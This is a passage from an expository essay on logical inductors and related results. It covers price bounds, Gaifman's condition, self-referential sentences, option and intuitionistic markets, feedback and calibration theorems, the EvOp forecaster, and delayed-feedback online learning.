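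Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that if a program can list infinitely many sentences that are consistent with each other and with Γ, then their final prices all stay above some fixed positive number. This matters for theories with infinitely many axioms, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Suppose the market is over pure logic, with no axioms about the symbol "∈" ("is a member of"). If each ZFC axiom had a final price of 50 cents and the market treated them as independent coin tosses, the first n of them together would cost 2⁻ⁿ dollars, and the whole theory would have probability 0. If ZFC is consistent, the theorem rules this out, because it applies to the sentences "the first n axioms of ZFC are all true", for every n. To see why, we can adapt the trader above so that it spends 50 cents on the first such sentence it finds below 50 cents, 25 cents on the first it finds below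 25 cents, and so on. All of its purchases are then true together in some plausible worlds.

### A lower bound from description length

How close to 0 can the final price of an independent sentence be? Let κ(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest input that makes a fixed universal computer print φ. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a positive constant C, the same for all sentences, such that

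P∞(φ) ≥ C · 2^−κ(φ) if Γ does not refute φ, and

P∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C · 2^−κ(φ) if Γ does not prove φ.

The bound can be explained with a trader that divides $1 among all inputs to the computer. For each input of n bits, the trader sets aside 2⁻ⁿ dollars to spend on the sentence that the input makes the computer print. The total is at most $1 because no valid input is the beginning of another. The trader then has at least 2^−κ(φ) dollars to spend on the sentence φ. If the price of φ fell to a thousandth of that amount, the money would buy 1,000 shares. In worlds where φ is true, the trader would be ahead by at least $998, even if it lost everything else. Without a constant C, the prices of some sentences would fall to a millionth of the amount set aside for them, others to a billionth, and so on. By saving part of each sentence's money for lower prices, the trader could make unlimited gains.

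The bound is extremely low for sentences with long descriptions. It is about one millionth of C for a 20-bit description and about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ of C for a 200-bit one. C also depends on the market and on the choice of computer, so the theorem doesn't give a numerical bound for any actual sentence.

The same approach lets a logical inductor predict a sequence of observations. Suppose the language has symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on that no axiom mentions, each standing for an unknown bit. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction gives every finite string of bits a weight based on the programs that produce it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the final price of each string is at least a fixed fraction of that weight. They also prove that the reverse bound fails, because Solomonoff's weights give probability 0 to the set of all completions of PA, while a logical inductor over pure logic gives it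 a positive probability.

### Different markets, different final prices

These theorems allow a wide range of final prices for each independent sentence, and two logical inductors over the same theory can settle on different prices within that range. We can show this by adding one trader to TradingFirm, the part of the algorithm that combines all the traders' orders. The new trader has $12, enters at full weight, and buys 0.8 − p shares of φ on each day that the price p is below 80 cents.

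Suppose φ is independent and its final price is below 80 cents. The trader eventually spends its $12 and gets more than 15 shares, because it always pays less than 80 cents per share. In worlds where φ is true, it is more than $3 ahead. But the firm's total worth is always below $1, and the other traders' weighted losses are at most $2, so the new trader can never be $3 ahead. The final price of φ must therefore be at least 80 cents.

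The market is still a logical inductor because the new trader can lose at most $12, which raises the profit cap for trader k with budget b from 3 × 2^(k+b) to 15 × 2^(k+b) dollars, still a finite amount. If we give the $12 to a trader that buys "not φ" instead, φ ends at 20 cents or less. No proof can show that either market is wrong about φ. The final price of an independent sentence partly reflects how much money the algorithm initially gives to traders with each opinion, much as a Bayesian's conclusions reflect a prior. If Γ proves φ, the extra $12 can only delay the price's convergence to $1.

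### Every instance proved, the whole claim open

A universal claim ("for every x, …") may be independent even though each of its instances is a theorem. The standard example is the consistency of PA, whose instances are the sentences "no proof of a contradiction from PA has n or fewer symbols", one for each number n. If PA is consistent, it proves each of these, because there are only finitely many strings of that length to check. The price of each instance therefore goes to $1.

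Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger result for any computable function f, however fast it grows. The day-n price of the sentence "no proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches $1 as n grows. A logical inductor over PA also assigns prices approaching $1 to such sentences about stronger theories such as ZFC, if those theories are consistent. Logical inductors also come to assign low prices to the claim that an inconsistent theory is consistent, at least for theories that an efficient program can list, and often long before the contradictions turn up. Without this second result, the first would be weak, since a rule that assumes every theory is consistent until somebody finds a contradiction would also satisfy it.

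The whole claim, "for every n, no proof of a contradiction has n or fewer symbols", is independent of PA by Gödel's theorem, so its final price is strictly between $0 and $1, even though the price of every instance ends at $1. This is possible because PA's axioms don't completely fix what a number is. Some completions of PA have "non-standard" numbers, larger than 0, 1, 2 and every other ordinary number, and one of these is the length of a supposed proof of a contradiction. Each ordinary instance is still true in these completions, so the deductive process can publish all of them without removing any completion in which the whole claim is false.

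A trader that believes in PA's consistency therefore can't force the price to $1 by buying every day, because the worlds with a non-standard contradiction always remain plausible. Garrabrant and colleagues defend this result on the grounds that a logical inductor should remain usable if we later add any consistent axiom, and "PA is inconsistent" is consistent with PA. But most mathematicians are close to certain that PA is consistent. They are thinking only of ordinary numbers, and for those the claim is true if all its instances are.

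### Gaifman's condition

Gaifman proposed in 1964 that probabilities should follow the instances. In symbols,

P(for every x, ψ(x)) = the limit, as n grows, of P(ψ(0) and ψ(1) and … and ψ(n)).

If PA is consistent, a market whose final prices met this condition would price the consistency of PA at $1. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that coherent probabilities satisfy the condition under the natural assumption that every possible world contains only the ordinary numbers.

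They also prove that if probabilities are coherent over PA and satisfy Gaifman's condition, then every true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1 and every false one has probability 0. The proof starts with claims that a finite check can decide. PA proves or refutes each of these, so coherence gives it the right probability. Gaifman's condition then extends this to claims of the form "for every x" and "there is an x" about such checks, then to claims with two alternating quantifiers ("for every x there is a y"), then three, and so on.

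No computable market can have final prices that are coherent and satisfy Gaifman's condition, because those prices would match the truth on every arithmetical sentence. "Its price ends above 50 cents" would then be a formula of arithmetic that defines the set of true arithmetical sentences, and Alfred Tarski proved that no such formula exists. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir knew of this obstacle in 1982 and suggested requiring definable probabilities only for elementary empirical sentences. Mercier and colleagues reply that this gives up the arithmetic, which was the reason for using a rich language.

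A weaker demand keeps the condition only for the simplest universal claims, whose instances a computer can check one by one. Logicians call these Π₁ sentences. Will Sawin and Abram Demski examined this demand at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in July 2013. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), which announced their paper, they proved that if final prices are 1 on all true Π₁ sentences and meet some plausible coherence conditions, then some short, true Π₂ sentences have arbitrarily low final prices. A Π₂ sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that …", followed by a condition that a computer can check. The twin prime conjecture, that for every x there is a pair of twin primes above x, is an example.

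### A sentence about its own falling price

A self-referring sentence shows why the weaker demand fails too. Take any computable market whose prices converge, and let S be the sentence

"for every x ≥ 1 there is a day y, later than day x, on which the price of S is below 1/x dollars".

Gödel's methods allow us to write such a sentence in arithmetic, because the market's prices are computable. Suppose that every true Π₁ sentence goes to $1, and that two sentences which exclude each other never have final prices adding up to more than $1. Now suppose S is false. Then for some x, the following sentence is true:

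A: "on every day after day x, the price of S is at least 1/x dollars".

A is a Π₁ sentence, since a computer can check each day's price, so the price of A goes to $1. A and S exclude each other, so the price of S must go to $0. This contradicts A, under which the price of S never falls below 1/x dollars. S must therefore be true, which means its price falls below every positive level and its final price is $0. If PA proves only true sentences, it can't refute S, so a final price of $0 violates non-dogmatism.

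Non-dogmatism, this weak form of coherence, and certainty about true Π₁ sentences therefore can't all hold in the limit of a computable market. Logical inductors give up the certainty, as A shows. If S had a final price of 0 in a logical inductor over PA, S would be true and PA couldn't refute it, so non-dogmatism would require a price above 0. The final price of S is therefore positive. Then for a large enough x, A is a true statement about the market's own prices, and PA proves each of its instances, since each concerns the price on only one day. But if the final price of S is 30 cents, for example, coherence prevents A from ending up above 70 cents, so the market never becomes certain of A.

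By contrast, Marcus Hutter and colleagues advocated both Gaifman's condition and non-dogmatism in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012). Sawin and Demski's result implies that no computable process approximates the probabilities that Hutter and colleagues defined.

Mercier and colleagues studied what is possible without Gaifman's condition. They construct a coherent assignment by going through all the sentences in order and accepting each one unless PA and the sentences accepted so far refute it. A computer can't carry this out, but it can guess that there is no refutation and correct itself if it finds one. For any given sentence, the guesses are eventually right. Mixing several such assignments gives probabilities between 0 and 1. They also prove that we can't do better, because no coherent assignment over PA is computable and none can be approached steadily from below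 or from above. At any finite step, we don't know whether our estimate is close to the limit, or even whether it is too high or too low.

The final prices of a logical inductor over PA are also coherent and can be computed only in the limit, so this criticism fully applies to them. It applies less to the daily prices, which are computable but not fully coherent. Mercier and colleagues end by asking for a computable probability function that learns logically, and the daily prices nearly fit that description.

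### Replacing the share with an option

In a logical inductor, proofs from a fixed theory Γ determine which shares are certain to pay. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, want to bet on the truth of a sentence without relying on such a theory. They think we should trust a theory because it makes money on the market. They also object that the market gives no information about the relationship between P(x) and "there is an x such that P(x)". This is too strong, because if Γ includes the axioms of first-order logic, P(5) provably implies that there is such an x, so in the limit "there is an x" can't be cheaper than any of its instances. But the prices of the instances don't set an upper limit on its price. For example, "some proof of a contradiction exists" keeps a positive price although the price of every instance goes to 0.

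The repair is easy for Π₁ sentences. The issuer pays the holder $1 at once instead of waiting for a proof, and the holder has to return it if anyone finds a counterexample. If PA is consistent, someone who holds a share in its consistency keeps the dollar forever, and non-standard numbers have no effect on the bet.

Sentences with more quantifiers are harder to bet on. A bet that pays each day according to whether the sentence holds for the numbers up to that day can give the wrong answer forever. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give the example "there is an x that is at least as large as every y", which is false but would pay $1 every day, because x = t always works among the numbers up to t. They prove that no computable payment rule can avoid this kind of failure for all sentences. If a rule's payments converged to $1 for every true sentence and $0 for every false one, all arithmetical truth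 would reduce to a statement about a limit ("for every margin, there is a day after which every payment is within that margin of $1"). That statement has only three alternating quantifiers, which is too few to express all arithmetical truth.

They therefore turn the bet into a game between the holder and the issuer, based on the logician Jaakko Hintikka's game for explaining quantifiers. The holder of a share of "there is an x such that P(x)" may exchange it for a share of "P is true of at least one of these numbers", for any finite set of numbers the holder chooses. For a share of "for every x, P(x)", the issuer picks the finite set, and the holder must accept a share of "P is true of all these numbers" in exchange. The exchanges continue until no quantifiers are left and a computer can check who wins $1.

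This deals with the counterexample because the holder has to name a finite set of values for x first, and the issuer then wins by naming a larger y. Letting the holder name a set also helps when someone has proved that either 0 or 1 has the required property, but not which, because the holder can name both.

Ideally, a share would be worth $1 if its holder has a computable strategy that wins whatever the issuer does, but no market with computable prices can reward every winning strategy. We can see why from S, now defined using the prices of the options market. If S is true, the holder can win, because whatever x the issuer names, the holder can search until they find a later day on which the price of S is below 1/x dollars. If S is false, the issuer can win by naming an x for which no such day exists. So one side has a computable winning strategy in either case. If the winning side always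 determined the final price, S would end at $1 if it is true and at $0 if it is false. But a final price of $1 would make S false and a final price of $0 would make it true, so the winning side can't always determine the price.

In Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's market, the players are polynomial-time programs that may pass on any given day, so a game can continue without paying anyone. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that traders lack the usual incentive to push a sentence's price up to their own probability for it. The market gives a better answer than a logical inductor on the consistency of PA, but the difficulty returns for sentences of the form "for every x there is a y". The options also weaken the link between proofs and prices, because a holder who proves that a suitable number exists earns nothing without also finding the number or a finite set that contains it.

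### Markets without classical logic

A logical inductor also assumes that "φ or not φ" is true in every plausible world. One share of φ and one share of "not φ" are therefore worth $1 together from the first day, even if φ is independent and neither share will ever pay. Demski objects in *Market Logic I* that if the market's rules already contain classical logic, the coherence of its final prices is no argument for classical logic or classical probability.

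Demski sketches a market in goods of any kind, priced between $0 and $1, and asks what logic results. One good implies another if exchanging the first for the second can never lose money. The negation of a good is a short position in it, worth $1 minus the good's price. Demski also reports that Sam Eisenstat has worked out a version of logical induction with intuitionistic logic, which does not assume "φ or not φ". In that version, the prices of φ and "not φ" don't have to add up to $1, but adding the assumption "φ or not φ" restores the usual probabilities.

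*Logical Share Splitting*, a related proposal from 2023, gives a practical reason for dropping the assumption. It describes a market meant to reward people for finding proofs. Traders can exchange a share of A and a share of B for a share of "A and B" and a share of "A or B". With classical logic, someone who holds both A and "not A" can exchange them for a worthless share of "A and not A" and a share of "A or not A" worth $1, and cash out without proving anything. Once everyone has done so, nobody has a reason to look for a proof. Without the assumption, "A or not A" pays only if someone settles A. Logical inductors don't have this problem, because the deductive process supplies the proofs whether or not the traders want them. A comment on *Market Logic II* notes that shares in the 2023 market eventually pay all or nothing, while Demski's goods can have values in between.

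Demski's market is only a sketch, but we can check which of the traders in this section would still make money in it. The trader that buys below 40 cents and sells above 60 would, because it uses no logic. The trader that buys with halving stakes would not, because Demski values a trader's holdings at current prices instead of by what they would pay in each plausible world. By the time this trader has bought its tenth share, the price is below 0.1 cents and all ten shares together are worth less than a cent. It therefore can't stop the price of an independent sentence from falling to 0. Non-dogmatism depends on counting gains in worlds that are merely possible, so a market that doesn't count them needs another argument for non-dogmatism.

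Switching to intuitionistic logic doesn't avoid Sawin and Demski's result either. The argument about S needs the market to respect only one piece of logic, that A and S can't both have high prices because they exclude each other, and intuitionistic logic keeps that rule.

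## Feedback theorems: learning from outcomes that arrive late

If a proof shows that φ implies ψ, a trader can buy one sentence and sell the other, regardless of their content. But many outcomes are evidence about open questions without logically implying anything about them. For example, a proof that one digit of π is a 7 doesn't determine any other digit, but if about a tenth of the first million digits are 7s, we would price "the next digit is a 7" at about 10 cents. Traders can learn such frequencies only from resolved sentences, and the market may have to price the next sentence long before the previous one resolves.

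### Digits that look random to the market

Garrabrant and colleagues study the sentences "the Ack(n,n)th decimal digit of π is a 7", for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. In its usual version, Ack(3,3) is 61 and Ack(4,4) is 2^(2^(2^65,536)) − 3. The nth sentence is short enough for a trader to write down on day n, but finding the digit takes far longer. A long enough computation eventually settles every sentence in the sequence.

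The digits of π are fixed, so they can only look random relative to some limited method of predicting them. To make this precise, give each sentence φᵢ in a sequence a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, such that the weights add up to infinity. If all the weights are 0 or 1, they simply pick out an infinite subsequence. An efficient program must be able to calculate the weights from the price history, and they must vary continuously with the prices, just like a trader's orders. Let tᵢ be 1 if Γ proves φᵢ and 0 if Γ refutes it. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every such weighting,

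(w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) → p as n grows.

In other words, no efficient method of selecting sentences, even one that uses the market's prices, finds a group that is true more or less often than p. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that under this condition, the price of φₙ on day n approaches p. They call such prices timely because the market reaches the right price for the nth sentence by day n, however late the sentence resolves.

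Suppose p is 10% but the price keeps falling to 6 cents or less. A trader can phase in purchases as the price drops from 8 cents to 6, and never hold more than one unresolved share. The amounts it buys of each sentence form a weighting, so the definition guarantees that about 10% of its shares pay out. It pays at most 8 cents for shares that are worth 10 cents on average, so its profits grow without limit. The definition has to include weightings that depend on prices, because otherwise prices might be low mainly on the sentences that turn out to be false.

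If all the sentences are theorems, p is 1, and the result implies that their day-n prices approach $1. For the Ackermann digits, the price of 10 cents depends on an unproved assumption. The assumption is strong because the digits must be unpredictable even to a trader who can look up the market's prices, which may take much longer than polynomial time to compute. Real coin tosses would meet the definition with probability 1.

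Once the price is close to 10 cents, one more resolved digit hardly changes the price of the open ones.

### When a quick computation changes the odds

A single result matters more if it shows which kind of case we are dealing with. Take a slow program prg that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and a quick program helper. Garrabrant and colleagues mention the case in which prg(n) is more likely to be 2 when helper(n) is 17. Suppose, for example, that helper(n) = 17 for one n in ten, and that prg(n) is 2 in 80% of those cases and in 30% of the others. Then prg(n) is 2 in 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 30% = 35% of all cases.

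A market that priced every sentence "prg(n) = 2" at 35 cents would match the overall frequency, but a trader could still exploit it. The trader would run helper(n) first. If the result is 17, it would buy, for an average gain of 45 cents a share. Otherwise it would sell, for an average gain of 5 cents a share.

The theorem about a single frequency p doesn't apply here, since the weighting that selects the cases with helper(n) = 17 finds a frequency of 80%. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a more general version, in which the target pₙ may change from sentence to sentence and may even depend on the market's prices. An efficient program must be able to calculate pₙ from the price history by day n. If the weighted average of pᵢ − tᵢ goes to 0 for all the relevant weightings, then

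Pₙ(φₙ) − pₙ → 0.

In the example, pₙ is 0.8 if helper(n) = 17 and 0.3 otherwise. For large n, the price of "prg(n) = 2" on day n is therefore close to 80 or 30 cents, depending on the helper's result, even though prg(n) may need another billion days to finish. No proof connects the two programs, but traders learned the connection from earlier cases in which both had finished.

The price can't follow the helper's result until a trader can compute it. If helper(k) takes 2ᵏ steps and nobody can predict its result, the price on day k should be near 35 cents. By day 2ᵏ, an efficient trader has had time to run it. We can apply the theorem to a new sequence whose entry is "prg(k) = 2" on day 2ᵏ, for each k, and "1+1=2" on every other day. If prg(k) is still running and nothing else predicts its output better, the price on day 2ᵏ must be close to 80 or 30 cents, depending on the helper's result,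 for all large k. The theorem gives no bound on how large k must be.

### Calibration and bias

Calibration is a common way to check a market's prices without knowing the right probabilities. A market is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the sentences it prices near 80 cents are true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version of this for any efficiently computable sequence of sentences that Γ decides. Their result concerns the sentences φᵢ whose price on day i is between a and b, with weights that rise gradually from zero at the edges to keep the selection continuous. If there are infinitely many such sentences and their frequency of truth converges, it converges to a number from a to b. If the frequency doesn't converge, it still keeps returning arbitrarily close to that range.

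Good calibration is easy to fake. A forecaster who has proofs of eight sentences and refutations of two could price all ten at 80 cents and be perfectly calibrated. A stricter test measures the bias under a weighting, Bₙ, which is the weighted average of price minus truth value:

Bₙ = [w₁(P₁(φ₁) − t₁) + … + wₙ(Pₙ(φₙ) − tₙ)] / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

A weighting that selects the proven sentences reveals the fake, which has a bias of −0.2 on them. The recurring unbiasedness theorem states that, for every weighting of the kind defined above, Bₙ comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often. So if Bₙ converges, its limit is 0. The calibration result is the special case in which the weights select a range of prices.

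To see why, suppose Bₙ stayed below some negative level forever, so that the selected sentences were always underpriced on average. Then a series of traders could each spread a limited sum over a long run of purchases and earn a fixed rate of return. The market would be exploitable, so the bias can't stay negative, and by the same argument it can't stay positive. As the total weight grows, each new sentence changes Bₙ by less, so Bₙ can't go from clearly negative to clearly positive without passing close to 0.

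### Why a good forecaster can look badly calibrated

Recurring unbiasedness allows Bₙ to swing back and forth forever, and with correlated outcomes even a good forecaster can't prevent this. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the problem with a sequence they call "clusters". The first sentence says that the Ack(1,1)th digit of π is even. The next 10 all say that the Ack(2,2)th digit is even, the next 100 say this of the Ack(3,3)th digit, and so on. If nobody can predict these digits, the best price for every sentence is 50 cents. Here is how the record might look if the groups came out true, false, true, false and false:

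| Group | Sentences in it | Outcome | True sentences so far | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | true | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 10 | false | 1 of 11 | 9.1% |
| 3 | 100 | true | 101 of 111 | 91.0% |
| 4 | 1,000 | false | 101 of 1,111 | 9.1% |
| 5 | 10,000 | false | 101 of 11,111 | 0.9% |

When a group ends, it makes up at least 90% of all the sentences so far, so the share of the forecaster's "50%" sentences that have been true is either at least 90% or at most 10%, even though the forecaster has made no mistake on any day. The share passes through 50% only when moving between these extremes, as it does on day 202 in the table, when 101 of 202 sentences are true.

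The market can still learn to price these sentences at 50 cents. To prove this, Garrabrant and colleagues limit how much weight can fall on sentences whose outcomes arrive together. They use a deferral function f, which maps each day n to a later day f(n). A program must be able to calculate f(n) in time polynomial in f(n), so f may grow very fast. A weighting is f-patient if the weights from day n to day f(n) never add up to more than some constant C that is the same for every n.

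With f(n) = 10n, a group that starts on day n ends before day f(n), so a patient weighting gives each group a total weight of at most C, however many sentences it contains. Large groups therefore no longer dominate, and if the digits are unpredictable, the weighted frequency of truth goes to 50%. The theorem about changing targets pₙ requires its condition to hold only for patient weightings, so it applies to the clusters and gives a price close to 50 cents. The trader behind the theorem is also patient. It never holds more than one share in total that is unresolved or hasn't reached its deferral date, so losses on a single group can't ruin it.

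### Questions whose answers arrive in time

All the results so far that give the right price on every day assume something about the pattern of true and false sentences. The unbiasedness from feedback theorem makes no such assumption, but it covers only some of the days. Let f be a strictly increasing deferral function, and give weight only to the sentences of days f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on. If a program can decide the sentence of day f(n) in a number of steps at most proportional to f(n+1), then the bias Bₙ converges to 0. In practice, this condition lets a trader learn the outcome of each scheduled sentence before the market prices the next one.

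Suppose that deciding question k takes 2ᵏ steps, and start the schedule on day 2. Deciding question 2 takes 4 steps, so the next scheduled day can be day 4. Question 4 takes 16 steps, which allows day 16, and question 16 takes 65,536 steps. A permitted schedule is therefore

2, 4, 16, 65,536, …

and the theorem covers four questions in the first 65,536 days. The fifth comes on day 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits.

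The proof works with slightly denser schedules, because it only requires the number of steps to be polynomial in f(n+1). For example, it permits days 6, 8, 16 and 256, since 2⁶ = 8², 2⁸ = 16² and 2¹⁶ = 256². The next day on that schedule is 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. We could also start on day 3 and continue with days 8 and 256. Every question after the first belongs to some permitted schedule, but the theorem treats each schedule separately, and the bias may take longer to disappear on some than on others.

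This condition is only sufficient, so the theorem doesn't imply that prices are biased on the other 65,532 days. If the Ackermann digits are pseudorandom, for example, their prices approach 10 cents on all days, even though almost no answer arrives before the next question. The theorem also doesn't specify how many scheduled questions the market needs before its bias is small.

The trader used in the proof shows why timely answers help. It starts with a dollar, buys shares of each scheduled sentence in proportion to its current wealth, and sells them on the next scheduled day. By then, an efficient program can work out whether the sentence is true, so the price must be close to $1 or $0. Suppose the market charges 40 cents for sentences of which half are true, and the trader buys 0.03 shares for every dollar it has. A true sentence then increases its wealth by 1.8%, and a false one reduces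 it by 1.2%. Each pair of one true and one false sentence increases its wealth by about 0.6%, so its money doubles after about 240 sentences. It can never lose more than its first dollar, because it only stakes a fraction of what it has left.

### A coin used a thousand times

The clusters resemble an example in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016), a paper on the general problem of forecasting with ever longer delays. The goal is to use the results of small computations to predict the results of larger ones that would take too much computing power to run. For instance, someone with a physics simulator might try to predict where a ball ends up in a large environment after watching many runs in small ones. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor replace the computations with random outcomes, so that each prediction has a well-defined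 correct probability. An algorithm then has to choose among a list of forecasters, some of which may answer only some of the questions.

In the main example, the environment tosses a fair coin to decide the answer to one question, a second coin for the next 10, a third for the next 100, and so on. The forecasters must answer all the questions about a coin before they see how it landed. The penalty, or loss, for each answer is the squared difference between the forecast probability of heads and the outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails).

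The best forecast is always 50%, which costs 0.25 per question. Two "gamblers" always forecast 100% heads and 100% tails. They lose either nothing or 1 per question, which is 0.5 on average. After four coins and 1,111 questions, the total losses are:

| Forecaster | Fourth coin is heads | Fourth coin is tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 277.75 | 277.75 |
| Always heads | 0 to 111 | 1,000 to 1,111 |
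| Always tails | 1,000 to 1,111 | 0 to 111 |

At any point, one of the gamblers is far ahead of the best forecaster, no matter how badly that gambler did on the first three coins. The next coin may put that gambler behind the forecaster, because it decides nine times as many questions as all the earlier coins combined.

The usual measure of success in this field is regret, which is an algorithm's total loss minus that of the best forecaster on the list. The ordinary guarantee is that regret per question goes to 0. Here the 50% forecaster's regret is at least 166 after 1,111 questions, or 15% of the largest possible loss, and the percentage doesn't shrink with more coins. No other algorithm can avoid this problem, because to keep up with both gamblers it would have to lean towards the correct side of every coin, and with fair coins it will lean the wrong way infinitely often.

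Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor consider giving later questions less weight. If question n has a weight proportional to 1/n, every coin has about the same total weight and the gamblers lose their advantage. But if the kth coin determines the answers to 10^(10ᵏ) questions, each coin again has about ten times the weight of the one before. One could choose new weights for that environment, but the three compare this to building the best forecaster into the algorithm from the start.

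### The eventually optimal forecaster

Their solution is an algorithm called EvOp, which compares forecasters only on questions whose answers arrive one at a time:

1. Take two forecasters and find the first question on which their predictions differ by more than a chosen margin.
2. Wait for the answer and record both losses.
3. Find the next question on which they differ by that much, and repeat.

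The resulting list of questions is called an independent subsequence. To score a forecaster, EvOp compares its loss with that of each other forecaster. In each comparison, EvOp takes the forecaster's extra loss and subtracts a small allowance for every question compared. The largest result is the forecaster's score, with a handicap added for those further down the list of forecasters. On each question, EvOp copies the available forecaster with the lowest score.

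In the coin environment, such a comparison can use at most one question per coin, so long runs of identical outcomes no longer matter. It can use at most 4 of the first 1,111 questions. After 20 coins, the 50% forecaster has a total loss of 5 on the questions used, and each gambler has a total loss of about 10.

EvOp is eventually optimal. If some forecaster on the list gives the best possible predictions on a subsequence of the questions, and the answers to those questions all eventually arrive, then EvOp's loss on that subsequence converges to that forecaster's loss. The proof shows that the optimal forecaster's score stays bounded with probability 1, while the score of any forecaster that keeps disagreeing with it by a fixed amount goes to infinity. This leaves EvOp with a finite number of candidates, whose predictions all approach the optimal ones.

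If no forecaster on the list is optimal, the theorem guarantees nothing, even if one of them is excellent. The bounds on EvOp's speed also require a finite list of forecasters that make a prediction on every question and never stop disagreeing. Suppose that the answer to question t arrives by day g(t), and that forecasters who have just been compared on day t disagree again by day h(t). Starting at day 1 and applying g and then h repeatedly gives a day after which EvOp agrees with the optimal forecaster with probability 1 − p. The number of repetitions is proportional to the logarithm of 1/p. If the forecasters disagree all the time and g(t) = 10t, each repetition multiplies the day by 10. If g(t) = 2ᵗ, the days grow like 2, 4, 16, 65,536. "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" says that calling these bounds weak "is an understatement". If the outcomes come from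 running arbitrary programs, some answers never arrive and there is no bound.

The coin paper also leaves open how to extend its result to mathematics, where every sentence is simply true or false. This would require defining what it means for a sequence to look random to all efficient forecasters. Pseudorandomness relative to a market's prices is one such definition. "Logical Induction" cites the coin paper to justify using patient weightings. A logical inductor's prices also become coherent in the limit, a property EvOp may lack.

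### Later work on delayed answers

Other researchers have developed methods for delayed feedback that bound the regret after T questions for any sequence of answers, random or not. The simplest, which Marcelo Weinberger and Erik Ordentlich published in 2002, handles a fixed delay of d questions by running d + 1 copies of an ordinary algorithm in rotation. Each copy gets the answer to its last question before its next turn, much as in EvOp's comparisons, but together the copies use every question. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found that delay multiplies the regret if an adversary chooses the outcomes but only adds to it if they are random.

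For delays that vary, Kent Quanrud and Daniel Khashabi showed in 2015 that regret need not exceed a constant times √(T + D), where D is the sum of all the delays. *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and Zhang, 2025) improves on this for a class of losses that includes squared error, the same class that EvOp assumes. Its bound is of order ln T plus the smaller of M ln T and √D, where M is the largest number of answers missing at any one time.

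We can use these formulas to compare different kinds of delay over a million questions, asked one a day. The table leaves out constant factors and counts a delay only up to the last day, since answers that arrive later can't help.

| Delay of the answer to question t | Total delay D | General bound per question | Squared-error bound per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 1.0 × 10⁸ | 1.0% | 0.14% |
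| √t days | 6.7 × 10⁸ | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| t days | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 50% | 50% |
| 2ᵗ days | 5.0 × 10¹¹ | 71% | 71% |

As the number of questions grows, the percentages in the first two rows shrink towards 0, but those in the last two stay the same. The newer bounds are an improvement for moderate delays but don't help when the delay grows in proportion to t or faster. Many mathematical questions have delays that grow this fast, including any that take 2ᵗ steps to decide.

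The proof for squared error explains the difference. Qiu, Esposito and Zhang compare their forecaster with an imaginary one that has received all past answers on time. The distance between the two forecasts on day t is at most proportional to the share of past answers that are still missing. If 100 answers out of a million are missing, the two forecasts are almost the same. At the end of a group in the coin environment, about 90% are missing, and the forecasts might be completely different. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) generalizes this approach by splitting regret into a learning part, which doesn't depend on the delays, and a drift part, which the delays cause. *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) obtains nearly the same bounds with a single algorithm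 that doesn't need the type of loss to be specified in advance.

The closest result to unbiasedness from feedback is in Farina and Perdomo's *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026). In their example, a doctor predicts whether each patient has a disease but learns the answer only at a follow-up visit, while new patients keep arriving. Multicalibration requires the doctor's errors to average out to 0 when weighted by any test in a given class. A test is a function of the patient's data and the forecast, and it corresponds to the weights in Bₙ. Farina and Perdomo turn any algorithm that achieves low regret under delay into one that achieves multicalibration. In their main example, the total error is at most a constant times √(T + D), where T is the number of predictions and D is the total delay, so the average error goes to 0 as long as D grows more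 slowly than T².

This covers every question, not just a sparse schedule, but it fails for questions that take 2ᵗ steps. No method could succeed in the coin environment, because each new coin leaves any forecaster with a large average error about half the time. We could instead apply the doctor's algorithm to just the questions of days 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on, where each answer arrives before the next question. After N of these questions, the average error would be on the order of 1/√N. Ignoring the constant factor, an error of 10% would take about 100 questions, and the fifth already falls on day 2^65,536.

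## Conditional and future prices: the effect of an outcome before it is known

Even when an outcome ψ may not be known for years, we can estimate how it would change the price of an open question φ. We can use today's price of φ conditional on ψ, or the market's forecast of a later price.

### The price of φ if ψ is true

The conditional price of φ given ψ on day n is

Pₙ(φ | ψ) = Pₙ(φ and ψ) / Pₙ(ψ), or 1 if this ratio is above 1.

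Let φ be the twin prime conjecture and ψ be Zhang's weaker result about gaps between primes. Suppose that before Zhang's proof, φ cost 60 cents and ψ cost 80 cents. Since φ implies ψ, "φ and ψ" should also cost 60 cents, so the conditional price of φ given ψ is 60/80, or 75 cents. A proof of ψ would therefore raise the price of φ by 15 cents. If ψ already cost 98 cents, the rise would be only about 1 cent, because the price of φ would already reflect the likely proof of ψ.

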